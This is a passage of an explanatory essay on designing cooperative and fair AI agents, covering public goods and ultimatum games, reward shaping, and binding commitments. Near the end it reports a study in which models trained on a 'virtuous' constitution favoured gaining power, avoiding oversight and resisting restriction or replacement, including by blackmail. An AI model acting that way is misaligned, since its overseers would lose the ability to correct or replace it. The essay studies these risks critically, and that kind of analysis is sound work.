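In the running example *r* is 1.6, so on average half of a player's partners must be mirrors. Agents that always contribute don't help because their tokens arrive whatever the player does.

This also helps explain why the bot in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment influenced people so little. Even if it had copied one participant perfectly, each token would have returned only 0.75 to that participant.

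Hintze and Adami's mirrors detect a player's choice without error and respond in the same round, which real ones could not do. Each follows only one player at a time, whereas an agent in a real group would have to decide which of several people to copy. The model also leaves out the cost of mirroring, which matters if the agents are spending a principal's money.

### Fair agents in mixed populations

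An agent can encourage fairness by making fair offers or by refusing unfair ones. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, compared the two in a simulated ultimatum game with 100 simulated people as proposers and 100 as responders. Proposers offered either 50% or 10% of the money. Responders accepted either any offer or only the 50% offer. The simulated people tended to copy whoever in their role earned more, and could also copy the AI agents, whose strategies never changed.

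When people copied successful players very closely, AI proposers that always offered half had no effect, because they gave demanding and undemanding responders the same amount and so gave nobody a reason to become more demanding. About 58 AI responders that always insisted on half were enough to make everybody fair, because they made low offers unprofitable.

Song and colleagues then tried proposers that offered half to responders who would refuse anything less, and 10% to the rest. About eight of these proposers were enough to make it profitable for responders to be demanding, which in turn discouraged other proposers from making low offers by making those offers unprofitable.

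Offering each person the least they will accept is what a selfish proposer would do, so it is odd to call this disposition fair. It may eventually lead to fairer shares, but people who don't know how to bargain would get less until they learned, and they could reasonably reject a rule that treats them this way. The disposition also requires the agent to know exactly what each responder will accept.

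When people copied one another almost at random, a single strict AI responder was enough to make everyone fair. But any behaviour, good or bad, has a large advantage if one agent never abandons it while everyone else keeps changing. Strict responders are the most promising of these designs, and they might waste less if they refused with a chosen probability, though Song and colleagues did not test this.

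### Training for a moral standard

A developer could build a moral standard into the reward an agent learns from, instead of giving it a rule for each game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent rewarded for the two players' total would always cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. A partner could therefore exploit it by defecting in every round.

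A reward based on a rule can avoid this. The developer could reward the agent for its own points but deduct more than 2 whenever it defects on a partner who cooperated in the previous round. This deduction outweighs anything the agent could gain in the round by defecting. The agent remains free to stop cooperating with a partner who defects.

Hammond and colleagues list several changes to rewards that made simple learning agents more cooperative, including aversion to inequality, a penalty for inefficient outcomes and greater concern for future rewards. But because one developer can't change the objectives of everybody else's agents, they suggest at least removing from the training data or process dispositions that provoke conflict, such as vengefulness and seeing every deal as zero-sum. They also recommend testing agents with many kinds of partners and in situations where an agent has reason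 to think nobody is watching.

Competition could undo this training. A firm that compares two negotiating agents will probably keep the one that brings in more money, and an agent that always cooperates will do badly against defectors. Competition is less of a threat to an agent that stops cooperating with cheats, or one that refuses unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable. Such an agent can still lose to a tougher one in a market full of people who accept any offer.

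In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described by Hammond and colleagues, language models played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude's cooperation rate stayed at around 80% to 90%, GPT-4's started at around 70% and fell, and Gemini's was often below 60%. Selection for success therefore doesn't always destroy cooperation. But each population contained only one model, so Claude's agents did not have to compete with less cooperative models, as they would in an open market.

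### Commitments and contracts

Agents that could bind themselves could rely less on one another's dispositions. In the public goods game, the four players could sign a contract that requires each of them to give 20 tokens, but only if all four sign. If they all sign, each earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 if one refuses and nobody contributes. A selfish agent would sign, because it could no longer free-ride on the others by refusing.

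However, every player can veto the contract. Each of the other three gains 12 tokens from the contract, so an agent could demand up to 36 for its signature. The others would need a policy for such demands, and one option is to refuse them with a chosen probability.

Software agents might be able to cooperate without a court to enforce their contracts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that read each other's source code before playing the game once. Roughly, an agent cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A result in mathematical logic lets two such agents both complete the proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. They can cooperate even if their code differs, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

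Hammond and colleagues say this kind of transparency has no practical uses yet. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a proof of what it will do. A counterpart could instead run a copy of the agent to see what it does, but a seller who ran a copy of a buyer's agent might also learn the most it would pay.

Commitments can also make threats believable. Samin proposes treating a threat like an unfair offer. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. The fair outcome is worth 2 to each, forcing the other driver to swerve is worth 5, and a crash is worth -100. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve about 97% of the time. The threatening driver then averages slightly less than 2, so they would have done better not to threaten.

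This works only if the threatening driver takes the other driver's policy into account. A commenter on Samin's post objects that the threatening driver can just as easily commit to ignoring that policy, in the hope that the other driver will adapt. Both drivers have the same reason not to adapt, and if neither adapts, they risk a crash that both want to avoid.

Mistaken commitments are dangerous too. Hammond and colleagues describe a US missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues recommend restricting the commitments that agents can make, keeping people involved where the stakes are high, and designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. They also favour institutions that are harder to use for threats, such as unique identifiers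 that let agents build up reputations.

### Who sets the standard, and who can overrule it

All these designs need somebody to decide what counts as fair, and the leading developers differ on how much of that decision to leave to the model. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command that includes its published rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Under this approach, an agent should refuse a profitable but unfair offer only if the rules or its instructions call for it.

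Anthropic gives Claude's own judgement a larger role. It hopes Claude will be a "practically skillful ethical agent" without first having to settle difficult philosophical questions, according to passages from its constitution quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Such an agent might point out, without being asked, that a deal is unfair.

Neither obedience nor good character determines whether half is the fair share. If one developer chose the standard for agents on both sides, the agents would never disagree about it, but the developer would in effect set the terms of every deal between them. Raising the buyers' fair share from 50% to 55% would transfer money from all sellers to all buyers. A marketplace could instead consult both sides, set a public default, and let principals depart from it.

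Principals would gain little by exaggerating if both sides refused with a chosen probability. Suppose a responder demands 60 out of 100 from a proposer that considers half fair. The proposer agrees just under five times in six, so the responder averages slightly less than the 50 it could have had for certain. The agents therefore do not need a single imposed standard, although they lose some deals when they disagree.

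A model with firm values of its own may also be harder to correct. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on different written constitutions. One, based on Aristotle's ethics, described a virtuous agent with autonomy, dignity and a sense of its own worth. Another described a subordinate agent that accepts the goals people give it. A generic constitution prescribed helpful and harmless behaviour.

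The virtuous models endorsed more statements in favour of gaining power or avoiding oversight than the other models. In realistic workplace scenarios, they also resisted losing their powers more than the subordinate models did. The subordinate models were the easiest to control, but also the most willing to help with harmful requests. The models' stated attitudes differed in this way even when the safety training covered only ordinary harmful requests, so training a model to be good in one area can change its attitude to oversight.

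This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants agents with strong moral characters, but it's a bigger problem for some designs than for others. The virtuous constitution explicitly encouraged autonomy and self-worth, and an agent can pay compensation or refuse 37.5% of certain offers without either. Further training on the generic constitution didn't increase the risk. In the scenarios where models learned of a plan to restrict or replace them, asking people to reconsider counted as resistance, as did blackmail, though an agent that asks its firm to reconsider and then complies isn't hard to oversee.

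Anthropic responds to the general problem by putting safety ahead of Claude's other values, mainly because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. Commitments, however, are in direct tension with oversight, because letting someone cancel an agent's promises makes the agent safer but its promises less believable.

A deposit can reduce this tension where the stakes are moderate. Suppose an agent has promised to contribute 20 tokens in the public goods game, and breaking the promise would gain its principal 12. The principal could leave 15 tokens with a third party, who would give them to the other players if the agent didn't contribute. The others could then ordinarily rely on the promise, and the principal could still stop the agent in an emergency by giving up the 15 tokens.
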